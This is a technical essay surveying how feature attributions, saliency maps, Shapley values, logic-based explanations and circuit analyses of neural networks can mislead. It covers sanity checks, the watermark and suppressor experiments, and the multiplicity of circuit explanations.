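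Faithfulness tests that delete features and measure how much the prediction worsens don't detect this. Deleting the second microphone does worsen the prediction, so a map that highlights that microphone passes the test.

A few methods did give the suppressor exactly zero. One of them, Pattern, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, a measure of how much the two rise and fall together. In the microphone example the output is z, and if z is equally often 1 and −1, the covariances are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Wilming and colleagues attribute the success of such methods to their use of statistics from the training data, since the others use only the model. But using the data isn't enough, because a version of Shapley values that also accounts for correlations in the data still failed.

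Pattern has the opposite weakness. It gives the second microphone a score of zero, but a technician who unplugged that microphone because of the score would ruin the output. Haufe and colleagues in effect concede this when they describe a developer who wants to know which features a model uses in order to discard the rest. The statistical association property is the wrong requirement for that purpose.

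The property has two other limits as a definition of a correct map. First, it only restricts what a map may highlight, so a blank map satisfies it. Haufe and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient. Second, it considers features one at a time. Suppose the target is whether exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is on half the time, independently of the other. The two switches together determine the target, but knowing only one doesn't help predict it, so a map that highlighted either switch would violate the property. This is awkward because one use that Haufe and colleagues want to protect is discovering diseases that depend on complex interactions between genes. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear problems need clearer definitions of importance.

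These gaps matter less to Haufe and colleagues' broader argument that researchers should state a problem before devising a method to solve it. Their example is LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a network's behaviour near one input. The paper that introduced LIME never specified which features would be the correct ones to highlight, so whatever the algorithm highlights is important by definition and it can't be wrong. They want researchers to ask users what they need to know, write that down as a formal problem, and only then design a method, analyse it, and test it on artificial data where the right answer is known. They expect this to produce several definitions of correctness for different purposes. Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend a similar sequence, but Haufe and colleagues also provide a worked case in which a stated criterion separates some methods from others.

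It is much less clear how often suppressors mislead people in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that various methods failed to reject suppressors in simulations, but it also says that the size of the effect in real applications is hard to estimate and probably varies by field.

### Maps of scrambled networks

In the microphone example, the maps describe the network correctly but people misread them. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues raised a more basic worry, that some maps might hardly describe the network at all. They pointed out that some saliency maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines in a picture without using any network.

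"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared each method's maps with a chance baseline. One test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down until nothing learned was left. It also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact. Another test shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, though it did no better than chance on new images. If a method produces much the same map for these networks as for a properly trained network, the map can't help anyone debug that network.

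The networks included Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs, and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps using several measures, including how similarly two maps ranked the pixels.

The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. So did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarser map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation and its hybrid with Grad-CAM didn't change at all when the weights became random. With shuffled labels, guided backpropagation's maps changed visibly, but they still highlighted most of the digit and would have looked plausible to anyone who didn't know the labels were random.

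Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but replaces any negative number that reaches an inner unit in the backward calculation with zero. For example, suppose we change the output weights of the two-unit network from (2, 1) to (2, −1). At the input (2, 1) both inner units are on, and the true gradient is (0, 5), so a small change in the first input has no effect on the output. Guided backpropagation drops the second unit, whose number is negative, and returns (2, 2). This result is tidier, but it gives the wrong effect for a small change in either input.

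For gradient times input and integrated gradients, randomising the weights scrambled the signs of the scores almost at once, and the ranking of pixels lost any resemblance to the original. But with the signs dropped, the maps remained similar, and a person could still make out the shape of a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomised. This is probably because both methods multiply gradients by the image. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels have the value zero, so their scores are zero whatever the gradient is, and the outline of the digit appears in the map even if the gradient is pure noise.

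### Criticism of the tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that these results might be due to the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a map of a network with random weights may highlight it. A correct map of the trained network should highlight it too, and the two maps would then match even if the method were faultless. The paper suggests that ordinary photographs with one centred object could have the same problem.

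So they made tasks in which the right answer was different from "the object". In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each picture of a digit. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name what had been added, both to 99% accuracy. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name whichever object came from a particular list, which it did with only about 77% accuracy. In both tasks, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the relevant object for the trained network, and their maps looked clearly different from those of a random network.

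This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. The evidence is mainly example maps judged by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against, but here the experimenters knew in advance what the maps should show. Someone who uses the method on an ordinary photograph still learns nothing about the trained network if an untrained one would have produced the same map, whatever the reason for the match.

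Yona and Greenfeld also concluded that a test both methods can pass is too weak to distinguish between them. The microphone example supports this conclusion. Its gradient map consists of the network's weights, so scrambling the weights changes the map completely, yet the map still gives the suppressor a score of −1. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the version of the test that scrambles a network from the output layer down.

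Researchers still use the test, and sometimes read too much into it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed a lot when the weights were randomised, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model "sees". The result shows only that the maps depend on the weights, since a method that used the weights to generate random speckles would also pass the test.

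### Watermarks on cats and dogs

A network that has learned from its data is a harder case than a scrambled one, because its maps ought to reflect what it learned. A well-known 2019 study by Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues suggested that they do. They studied a network that told horses from cars, using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the layers and divides it among the units. The resulting map highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class than in the other, so the map seemed to have exposed a shortcut.

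Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether saliency maps would highlight a watermark even when it gave no clue to the answer. They took 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a clue to the answer. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. They trained networks of the same design on each version, using five random divisions of the data and five random starting points for each.

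The networks learned the shortcut where there was one. The table gives the probability that a network rates a randomly chosen dog as more dog-like than a randomly chosen cat. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks equally on both | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Equally on both | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
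| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Clark and colleagues divided the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels by that of all pixels for five methods: integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of Shapley values, two variants of LRP, and deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation. The ratio was around 2 when the test image had a watermark and around 1 when it didn't, regardless of how the network had been trained. An edge detector applied to the image alone gave a similar pattern. If attribution scores followed information about the target, the watermark should have scored much higher in the networks that had learned to treat it as a clue.

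Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio. Whether the watermark had been a clue in training or equally common on both animals accounted for only 2% or 3%. The difference was statistically significant and in the expected direction, but far too small to help someone reading a map. The watermark scored highest in the networks trained without watermarks.

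Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly follow visual salience, which is how much a thing stands out in the picture because of its brightness or edges. To separate brightness from edges, they repeated the experiment with the colour code reversed, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The photographs looked the same and the networks did equally well. But the watermark now scored lower than the same area without it under one variant of LRP and the version of Shapley values, and under integrated gradients in two of the three training conditions. It still scored higher under deconvolution and the other variant of LRP.

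The reversal makes sense for any method that multiplies by the input. Suppose a network's output is 2x for a single pixel, and the pixel is nearly white, at x = 0.9. The output and gradient times input are both 1.8. If the code is reversed so that black is 1 and white is 0, the same pixel has the value 0.1, and the network must compute 2 − 2x to give the same output. The gradient is now −2, so gradient times input is −0.2. The change of code alone has flipped the score's sign and reduced its magnitude to a ninth.

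A second experiment used 15,000 images of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and altered the lightness of whole images. Networks trained on dark images of animals and light images of vehicles fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on the same measure when lightness stopped being a clue. For four of the five methods, the training again made little difference to the maps, which gave lightness more importance in bright images and less in dark ones whether or not it had been a clue. Deconvolution behaved roughly as one would hope, giving lightness extra importance in both darkened and brightened images only when it had been a clue in training.

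The study is careful, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one in its title. It tested one standard kind of convolutional network, used the methods' default settings, and didn't include the plain gradient. Ignoring the signs of the scores may also have hidden a pattern, since the watermark's scores should lean in one direction if the network treats the watermark as evidence of a dog.

Part of the result may also have a different explanation. The performance of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on the balanced images when watermarks were added, so the watermark was affecting their outputs. A map that highlights the watermark may therefore correctly show what changes the output, even though it is no use for finding which pixels carry information. Comparing the scores with how much the watermark changed each network's output would test this. But this explanation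 can't account for the whole result, because with the reversed colours the scores fell although the pictures and the networks' performance stayed the same.

When Yona and Greenfeld trained networks for different tasks on the same pictures, their maps did pick out the relevant object. Their tasks required the networks to ignore one object and name another, whereas Clark and colleagues varied how useful a single patch was while the cat or dog remained the main evidence. The two studies also tested different methods. Maps may well reflect a gross difference in what networks have learned and still fail to distinguish a watermark that misleads a network from one it has learned to disregard, which is the difference that matters for finding shortcuts. In Clark and colleagues' study, the fall from 0.92 to 0.79 showed which networks relied on the watermark, while the maps would have made all of them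 look equally suspect.

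## Deriving attributions from axioms or from logic

Clark and colleagues could check whether saliency maps were correct because they had planted the watermark themselves. For an ordinary photograph, nobody knows which pixels a correct map would highlight. Deleting the highest-scoring pixels to see whether the output falls doesn't settle this, because the output may fall only because the altered picture is unlike the training data. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) wrote in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that every empirical test they could think of could not separate faults in the method from faults in the network or oddities in the altered images. They instead wrote down, as axioms, properties that any attribution should have, and looked for a method that satisfies them.

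### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' main example is the saturated network from the previous section, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), whose output has levelled off by x = 2, so its gradient there is 0. To say that x contributed something, we need to compare it with a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. Under their sensitivity axiom, if an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and the network gives them different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. With a baseline of 0, the plain gradient breaks this axiom at x = 2.

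Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores. The gradient satisfies it, but LRP doesn't, and neither does DeepLIFT, a method that replaces the gradient at each unit with a ratio, the change in the unit's output since the baseline divided by the change in its input. Consider two networks whose inputs are never negative:

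max(0, x₁ − 1 − x₂)
max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − x₂)

The two networks always have the same output, which is 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). In the first network, the single unit's input rises by 2 (from −1 to 1) while its output rises by 1, so the ratio is ½ and DeepLIFT gives x₁ and x₂ the scores 1.5 and −0.5. In the second, the inner unit's output rises by 2 while x₁ rises by 3, and the outer unit passes its input on unchanged, so the scores are 2 and −1.

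Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, satisfies both axioms. It follows a straight line from the baseline b to the input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average for each feature by the distance that feature has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

For the saturated network, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is their product, 1, which is exactly how much the output has risen. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores always add up to F(x) − F(b). This property is called completeness, and programmers can use it to check their work. A computer approximates the integral by adding up gradients at points along the line, usually between 20 and 300 of them, and if the scores don't add up to roughly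 F(x) − F(b), it needs more points.

The method has been useful in at least one case that anyone could verify. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target, and noticed that several atoms in the same molecule got identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. This made them suspect a problem, which they confirmed by examining the architecture and finding that it didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

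Implementation invariance is more contestable than it looks. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that without it, the scores could carry information about the architecture. That information would contaminate scores meant to assign credit for an output, but it is useful to someone who wants to know how the network reaches that output.

### The choice of baseline

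The function f = x₁·x₂ has an output of 6 at the input (2, 3). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x₁ and x₂ a score of 3 each. With the baseline (1, 0), the straight path to the input is (1 + α, 3α), where α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which averages 1.5 along the path, and x₁ changes by 1, so the score for x₁ is 1.5. The gradient with respect to x₂ is x₁, which also averages 1.5, but x₂ changes by 3, so the score for x₂ is 4.5. Both pairs of scores add up to 6 and satisfy every axiom.

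Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is near zero, but here that excludes neither of these, nor many others:

| Baseline | Output there | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 0 |

They also want the baseline to convey a complete absence of signal. For images they suggest black, though they grant that an image of pure noise would work as well. They add that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. This last reason is heuristic in the sense used here, because it is based on how the results look.

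The choice of baseline affects which pixels can receive credit. A pixel that has the same value in the baseline and in the image gets a score of zero. With a black baseline, a cat's black fur therefore scores zero for the answer "cat", however the network uses it. The baseline is usually set to zero by default, and if Clark and colleagues left it there when they reversed the colour code, they also changed it from black to white.

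A baseline is easier to defend when the user's question supplies it. If a rejected applicant asks why a neighbour got a loan, the baseline is the neighbour's application. A user who asks only why a network classified an image as a cat hasn't specified a baseline.

### Shapley values

The other well-known attribution derived from axioms comes from game theory. In the 1950s Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a team should divide what they earn together, if we know what each smaller group would have earned. His answer was to let the members join one at a time, to credit each with the increase in earnings when they join, and to average over every possible order. For m members, with v(S) the earnings of group S, the share of member i is

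Σ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all groups S that don't include i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S have joined before i.

To explain a network, we treat the features as the members and the output as the earnings. In the two-unit network, we set each feature to zero until it joins. The output is 0 for (0, 0), 4 for (1, 0), 4 for (0, 2) and 6 for (1, 2). Whichever feature joins first adds 4 and the other adds 2, so each has a Shapley value of 3. Integrated gradients gives 2 and 4 from the same baseline, because this network has no biases and its gradient is (2, 2) all along the line.

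Integrated gradients and Shapley's method are both complete and linear (adding two networks together adds their scores), and both give zero to any input that the function ignores. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that always gives equal scores to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values. But they point out that averages over several paths, such as Shapley's method, can also satisfy all these axioms. They compare the two methods on min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the number that limits the result, while Shapley's method gives ½ to each. They write that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer either.

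Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be ordered in 10,000 factorial ways. SHAP, a popular 2017 software tool, therefore estimates the values from samples, usually filling in missing features with values from other inputs instead of zeros. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that KernelSHAP, a version that works on any model, has Shapley's properties only in the limit of infinitely many samples, and that random variation in a finite sample can violate some of them. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) report little or no correlation between SHAP's results and the exact values in their experiments. The theorems apply to the exact values, so a user who trusts SHAP because of the theorems also needs evidence that the estimate is close.

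### What complete and linear scores can miss

With only one input, completeness leaves no choice about the score, which has to be the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Here are three networks with the same score at x = 2, from a baseline of 0:

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score of x | Output at 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
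| 2x − 3·max(0, x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

A user can't tell from the score whether a small increase in x would raise the output. Suppose they answer "yes" with probability p whenever the score is 1. They are then right about the first network with probability p and about the third with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1 for any p, so on average across the two networks the user does no better than by tossing a coin.

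*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves that this problem is general. Any attribution method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The theorem assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, so that a model's behaviour near the input doesn't determine its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

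The proof needs little more than the axioms. To any network, we can add a function of only one pixel that is zero at both the baseline and the input but has any slope we choose at the input. By linearity, the new scores are the old scores plus the scores of the added function, which are all zero. The other pixels score zero because the added function doesn't depend on them, and by completeness the remaining pixel's score is the difference between the function's values at the input and the baseline, which are both zero. So the scores stay the same, while the network's response to that pixel can be whatever we choose. (SHAP usually compares the input with an average over many inputs, but we can choose a function whose scores are zero there too.) The construction needs some room between the baseline and the region the user is asking about, because the added function has to return to zero there.

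Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to tasks that people use these scores for, such as describing a model's behaviour near an input, finding out whether it relies on a spurious feature, and telling someone what to change to get a different decision. A person refused a loan might see a large positive score for "number of accounts" and open another account, even though the model behaves like the third network in the table.

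This theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't show that the scores are useless on the networks people actually train, which may seldom contain such compensations. It also doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which isn't complete and gives the slopes ½, 0 and −1 correctly. The user may also know something that narrows the class of models. If a bank builds its model so that the output never falls as income rises, the third network is impossible and a positive score at least rules out a harmful effect of more income.

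The simplest remedy, shown in the last column of the table, is to run the network at x = 2.1 and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users state their task concretely, and find that repeatedly evaluating the model can then outperform many complicated attribution methods. This works best for narrow questions. Learning how an output responds to every combination of changes in a thousand pixels would take far more evaluations than anyone can run, and we cannot prove anything about the inputs between those we tested unless we know how sharply the output can change.

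### Explanations that guarantee the output

A lamp lights when its lock is off and somebody is pressing exactly one of its three buttons. Right now the lock is off and nobody is pressing anything, so the lamp is dark. Most people would explain this by saying nobody is pressing a button. They wouldn't mention the lock, because the lamp would be dark whether the lock was on or off.

Logic-based explanation makes a definition out of this intuition. Let κ be the classifier and v the actual input. A set of features X is sufficient if every possible input x satisfies

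if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v)

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set from which we can't remove any feature without losing the guarantee. For the lamp, we start with all four features and try removing them one at a time. With the buttons unpressed, the lamp is dark for both positions of the lock, so we can remove the lock. If we also removed the first button from the set, it could be pressed while the lock is off, and the lamp would light, so we have to keep it. The same is true of the other two buttons. The only abductive explanation is that all three buttons are unpressed.

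Such a set is the smallest only in the sense that it contains nothing unnecessary. Suppose an alarm sounds if there is smoke, or if there is both heat and gas, and all three are present. Both "smoke" and the longer "heat and gas" are abductive explanations. A user who sees only "smoke" might wrongly think that removing the smoke would silence the alarm.

The approach also answers "why not?" questions. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the output if they vary while the rest stay fixed. The lamp has three of these, one for each button. Every abductive explanation includes at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, and vice versa, which helps programs list them all.

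These definitions also reveal a fault in some models that people regard as easy to read. Marques-Silva and Huang present the lamp's rule as an abstract function of four yes-or-no features and write it as a decision tree, which tests one feature after another until it reaches an answer. The path for the dark lamp tests all four, so anyone reading the path as the explanation would list the lock among the reasons. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, reports that paths in decision trees can contain any amount of such redundancy.

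### Relevance against contribution

Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one abductive explanation. They then compute exact Shapley values for the lamp, counting lit as 1 and dark as 0, and treating all sixteen settings as equally likely. The lock, which is irrelevant, gets about +0.17, the largest score of the four, while each button gets about −0.12. They conclude that using Shapley values to explain models is "fundamentally flawed".

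They also checked every function of four yes-or-no features, apart from the two constant ones. In 61.7% of these 65,534 functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the largest score for some input, as in the lamp example. The percentages are lower when each combination of a function and an input is counted separately. Of roughly 1.05 million combinations, at most about 10% had an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one, and 0.16% had one at the top. Nobody knows how these proportions carry over to trained networks, because a list of all possible functions isn't a sample of the ones that training produces. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) acknowledges that checking every function is impractical beyond a few features.

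The lock's score is positive because the lamp is more likely to be lit when the lock is off. The lamp is lit in 3 of the 16 possible settings, but in 3 of the 8 where the lock is off. Marques-Silva and Huang reject any defence of the score based on its sign, since the lock plays no part in making the lamp dark and changing it wouldn't light the lamp. They are right about this particular case, but a Shapley value averages over situations in which other features are unknown, and in some of those the lock matters. A defender could say that the two methods measure different things, and that neither refutes the other.

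The drawback of this defence is that the axiom is easy to misread. Marques-Silva and Huang quote an earlier paper in support of Shapley values, according to which a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. The axiom applies only to features that never change the function's output, for any input. The lock does change the output when somebody presses one button. A reader who takes "the prediction" to mean the prediction for one particular input will wrongly conclude from the theorem that a feature with no influence on that prediction must get zero.

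Marques-Silva gives a case that is harder to defend. A model has three features, and its output is ½ whenever the first is 1. If the first is 0, the output is 0 unless the third is 1, in which case it is 4.5 or 2.25 depending on the second. At the input (1, 1, 2), the output is ½, and the first feature alone guarantees it. Yet that feature's Shapley value is exactly 0. Fixing it at 1 lowers the expected output when the other features are unknown and raises it when the third is known to be 2, and the weighted changes cancel. The other two features get −0.0625 and −0.25. (Marques-Silva treats outputs that differ by up to ½ as equivalent. An output of 0 would then count as unchanged and the example would fail, but it works with any smaller tolerance.) The zero could mislead even someone interested in expected outputs, since it doesn't show that the feature has two effects of opposite sign.

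The fault lies in the choice of v, the quantity to be divided, rather than in Shapley's way of dividing it. Suppose we set v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the actual output, and to 0 if they don't. For the lamp, only groups that contain all three buttons have the value 1, so each button gets ⅓ and the lock gets 0. Marques-Silva describes several recent proposals that use abductive explanations to measure importance. They still give each feature a score but change what it measures, and Shapley's axioms are equally compatible with the old measure and the new one.

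This definition of relevance can also be disputed. The guarantee must hold for every possible input, including images no camera would produce, so a feature may count as relevant only because of unrealistic cases. Some researchers try to infer constraints that describe realistic inputs and compute explanations within them, but the guarantee is then only as reliable as the constraints. The second microphone would also count as relevant, because the output isn't guaranteed without it.

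### The cost of a guarantee

To release a feature, a program must prove that no setting of the free features changes the output. For the lamp, it can try every setting. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ settings, about 10²³⁶, so the program must analyze the model's structure instead. It usually translates the model into logical formulas or linear inequalities and passes them to an automated solver.

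How hard this is depends on the model. Efficient procedures exist for decision trees and for classifiers whose output never falls when a feature rises. For random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, the problem is intractable in the worst case, although Marques-Silva reports that solvers do well in practice. Neural networks have been difficult since researchers first tried them in 2019, and in his survey Marques-Silva still describes medium-sized and large networks as a challenge. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue that efficient algorithms for rigorous attribution scores are unlikely to exist even for some restricted classes of classifier.

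Recent progress has come from distance-restricted explanations, which guarantee the output only for inputs within a chosen distance of the actual one. Researchers can find them using existing tools for proving that a network has no adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so as to change the output. Marques-Silva says this has significantly increased the size of network that can be handled. The program still has to run the tool roughly once for each feature, or about 50,000 times for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, unless it groups the pixels into patches. The explanation also depends on the chosen distance, much as integrated gradients depends on the baseline. If the distance is tiny, the output may be constant throughout the region, in which case the explanation is the empty set.

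Explanations can also be too long to use, for example when the guarantee depends on 3,000 pixels. Researchers have therefore relaxed the definition to include sets of features that make a different output improbable instead of impossible. This shortens the explanation but allows some exceptions.

### From the score to the network

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness for nearly every function, including a network with random weights, so completeness can't be evidence that a map reflects anything the network learned. Integrated gradients highlighted Clark and colleagues' watermark whether or not the watermark was a clue, and doing so violated none of the method's axioms.

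Retraining exposes a similar gap. Suppose two features carry almost the same information, such as a person's height in their passport and in their medical record. One training run may produce a network that relies mainly on the first, and another run an equally accurate network that relies mainly on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each network must put a different feature first each time, so it can't also be stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, builds a theory on this observation, with 305 theorems whose proofs were checked by computer. Its central argument takes only four lines. The computer can confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions fit a particular network. The instability is harmless for someone studying one fixed network, but it matters to a scientist who wants to learn from the ranking which measurement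 is related to a disease.

An abductive explanation is a much stronger claim about the network. The claim is that no input of a certain kind changes the output, and a single counterexample would refute it. If a bank proved that an applicant's income and debts guarantee a refusal, it would know that a different address could not have reversed the decision. But the definition depends only on inputs and outputs, so two networks that compute the same function in different ways have the same abductive explanations. The lamp might contain a circuit that counts the pressed buttons, or a list of the three combinations that light it. The proof that the lock is irrelevant to the lamp being off would be the same for both, so somebody would have to open the lamp to find out which it contains.

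## Claims about internal mechanisms: rival accounts and chance results

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability record a network's activations, or change them during a calculation, so they can make claims about how the network reaches an answer as well as which answer it reaches. Such claims ought to be easier to test than a heat map, but how much easier depends on the specific claim.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the field's methods into those that only observe a network and those that intervene in it. Probes belong to the first group, so a successful probe supports only the claim that a layer contains information the probe can decode.

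Sparse autoencoders are also an observational method. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. Researchers call each entry in the list a latent and hope that it stands for one recognisable feature, such as a mention of the weather. They usually claim that the original network learned these features and computes with them, which goes well beyond the observation that the list can rebuild the activations.

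Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define a circuit as the smallest part of a network that produces a given behaviour. Proposing a circuit is a causal claim, and researchers usually test it with an intervention. They switch off everything outside the proposed circuit and check that the behaviour survives.

### Two algorithms for one lamp

Suppose a lamp has two switches and lights when exactly one of them is on, a rule called exclusive-or. One algorithm checks whether at least one switch is on and whether both are on, and lights the lamp if the first condition is true and the second is false. Another checks whether only the first switch is on and whether only the second is on, and lights the lamp if either condition is true.

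| Switches | At least one on | Both on | Only first on | Only second on | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off, off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Dark |
| On, off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Lit |
| Off, on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Lit |
| On, on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Dark |

We can't learn which of the two algorithms is inside by watching the lamp, because they produce the same output for every input. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence and meets the stated criteria. Neither algorithm is identifiable from inputs and outputs alone.

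Now suppose that the lamp contains a small network with two inner units:

h₁ = r(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = r(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
output = h₁ − 2h₂

Here each x is 1 if its switch is on and 0 if it is off, and r again replaces negative numbers with zero. The lamp lights if the output is above ½. When both switches are on, h₁ is 2. If we then run the network with both switches off but force h₁ to be 2 instead of 0, the output becomes 2 and the lamp lights.

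The first algorithm predicts this if h₁ stands for "at least one on" and h₂ for "both on", because the transplant makes h₁ true and leaves h₂ false. The second algorithm predicts that the lamp will stay dark. Both of its inner values are 0 whether the switches are both off or both on, so copying a value from one case to the other changes nothing. The intervention therefore refutes the second algorithm as an account of these two units.

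It can't settle everything, though. The value of h₁ is 0, 1 or 2, so it could also be described as a count of the switches that are on. Both descriptions fit every possible transplant of h₁ and h₂ if we record only whether the lamp lights. To tell them apart, we have to record the output itself, which is 2 if the transplanted value comes from a run with both switches on and 1 if it comes from a run with only one on.

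Redundancy causes a different problem. A larger network could run both algorithms side by side and light the lamp if either one outputs "on". The lamp still works perfectly if we switch off either route, so each route alone passes the usual test for a circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves the point with an even smaller system, in which two units copy the same input and the output is on if either unit is. Each unit alone passes the test. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help us choose between the units, because they are interchangeable.

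A more specific intervention does help. With both switches off, we can force the first route's answer to "lit". If the lamp lights, the account that mentions only the second route is wrong. If the lamp also lights when we do the same to the second route, the account that mentions only the first is wrong too, which leaves the account that includes both. We could design these experiments because we knew where the two routes were. In a large network, a backup route may be active only for some inputs, and according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, finding interventions that would separate such routes is an open problem.

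### Eighty-five circuits

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the rival accounts that survive in networks small enough for a computer to try every possibility. In their main example, they trained a network with two inner layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or. They listed every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, ran each part alone, and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

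They then tried to interpret each of these circuits by labelling every unit with a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that was consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 complete labellings each, or about 45,500 in all. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for units whose values could be transplanted as in the lamp example. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

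Many of the labellings differ less than you would expect from the total. Méloux and colleagues print all 24 for one circuit in another network. The first two differ only in the final operation, and the two versions of it would give different results only if both units feeding it were off. No setting of the switches causes this, but forcing both units off would rule out at least one of the two labellings. So the total is huge partly because the test was weak, since the labellings had to agree only with activations that occur in normal running.

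Other disagreements are more serious. In twelve of the 24 labellings, one unit computes "not both" and its neighbour computes "neither", while the other twelve swap these roles. Both readings are possible because each unit, like h₁, has a different level for zero, one and two switches, and a person can put the cutoff between "true" and "false" either between the first two levels or between the last two. The 159 mappings are also harder to dismiss, because they had already passed an intervention test.

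As Méloux and colleagues widened the inner layers from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they searched only the sparser circuits. The median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. These figures exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Training a network to compute more logical operations at once, up to about four, reduced the number of accounts, presumably because this left less of the network spare.

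Nobody can run this search on a language model. The largest network Méloux and colleagues examined distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and they could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 working circuits. They accept that large models might behave differently, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

They also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions, so nobody has to choose between them. Likewise, someone who only wants to predict a network's behaviour could use any circuit that works. But someone who wants to remove a behaviour can't do so by disabling one of two sufficient circuits, because the other still produces it. A researcher who believes the network contains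 one true algorithm most needs evidence that rules out the alternatives.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

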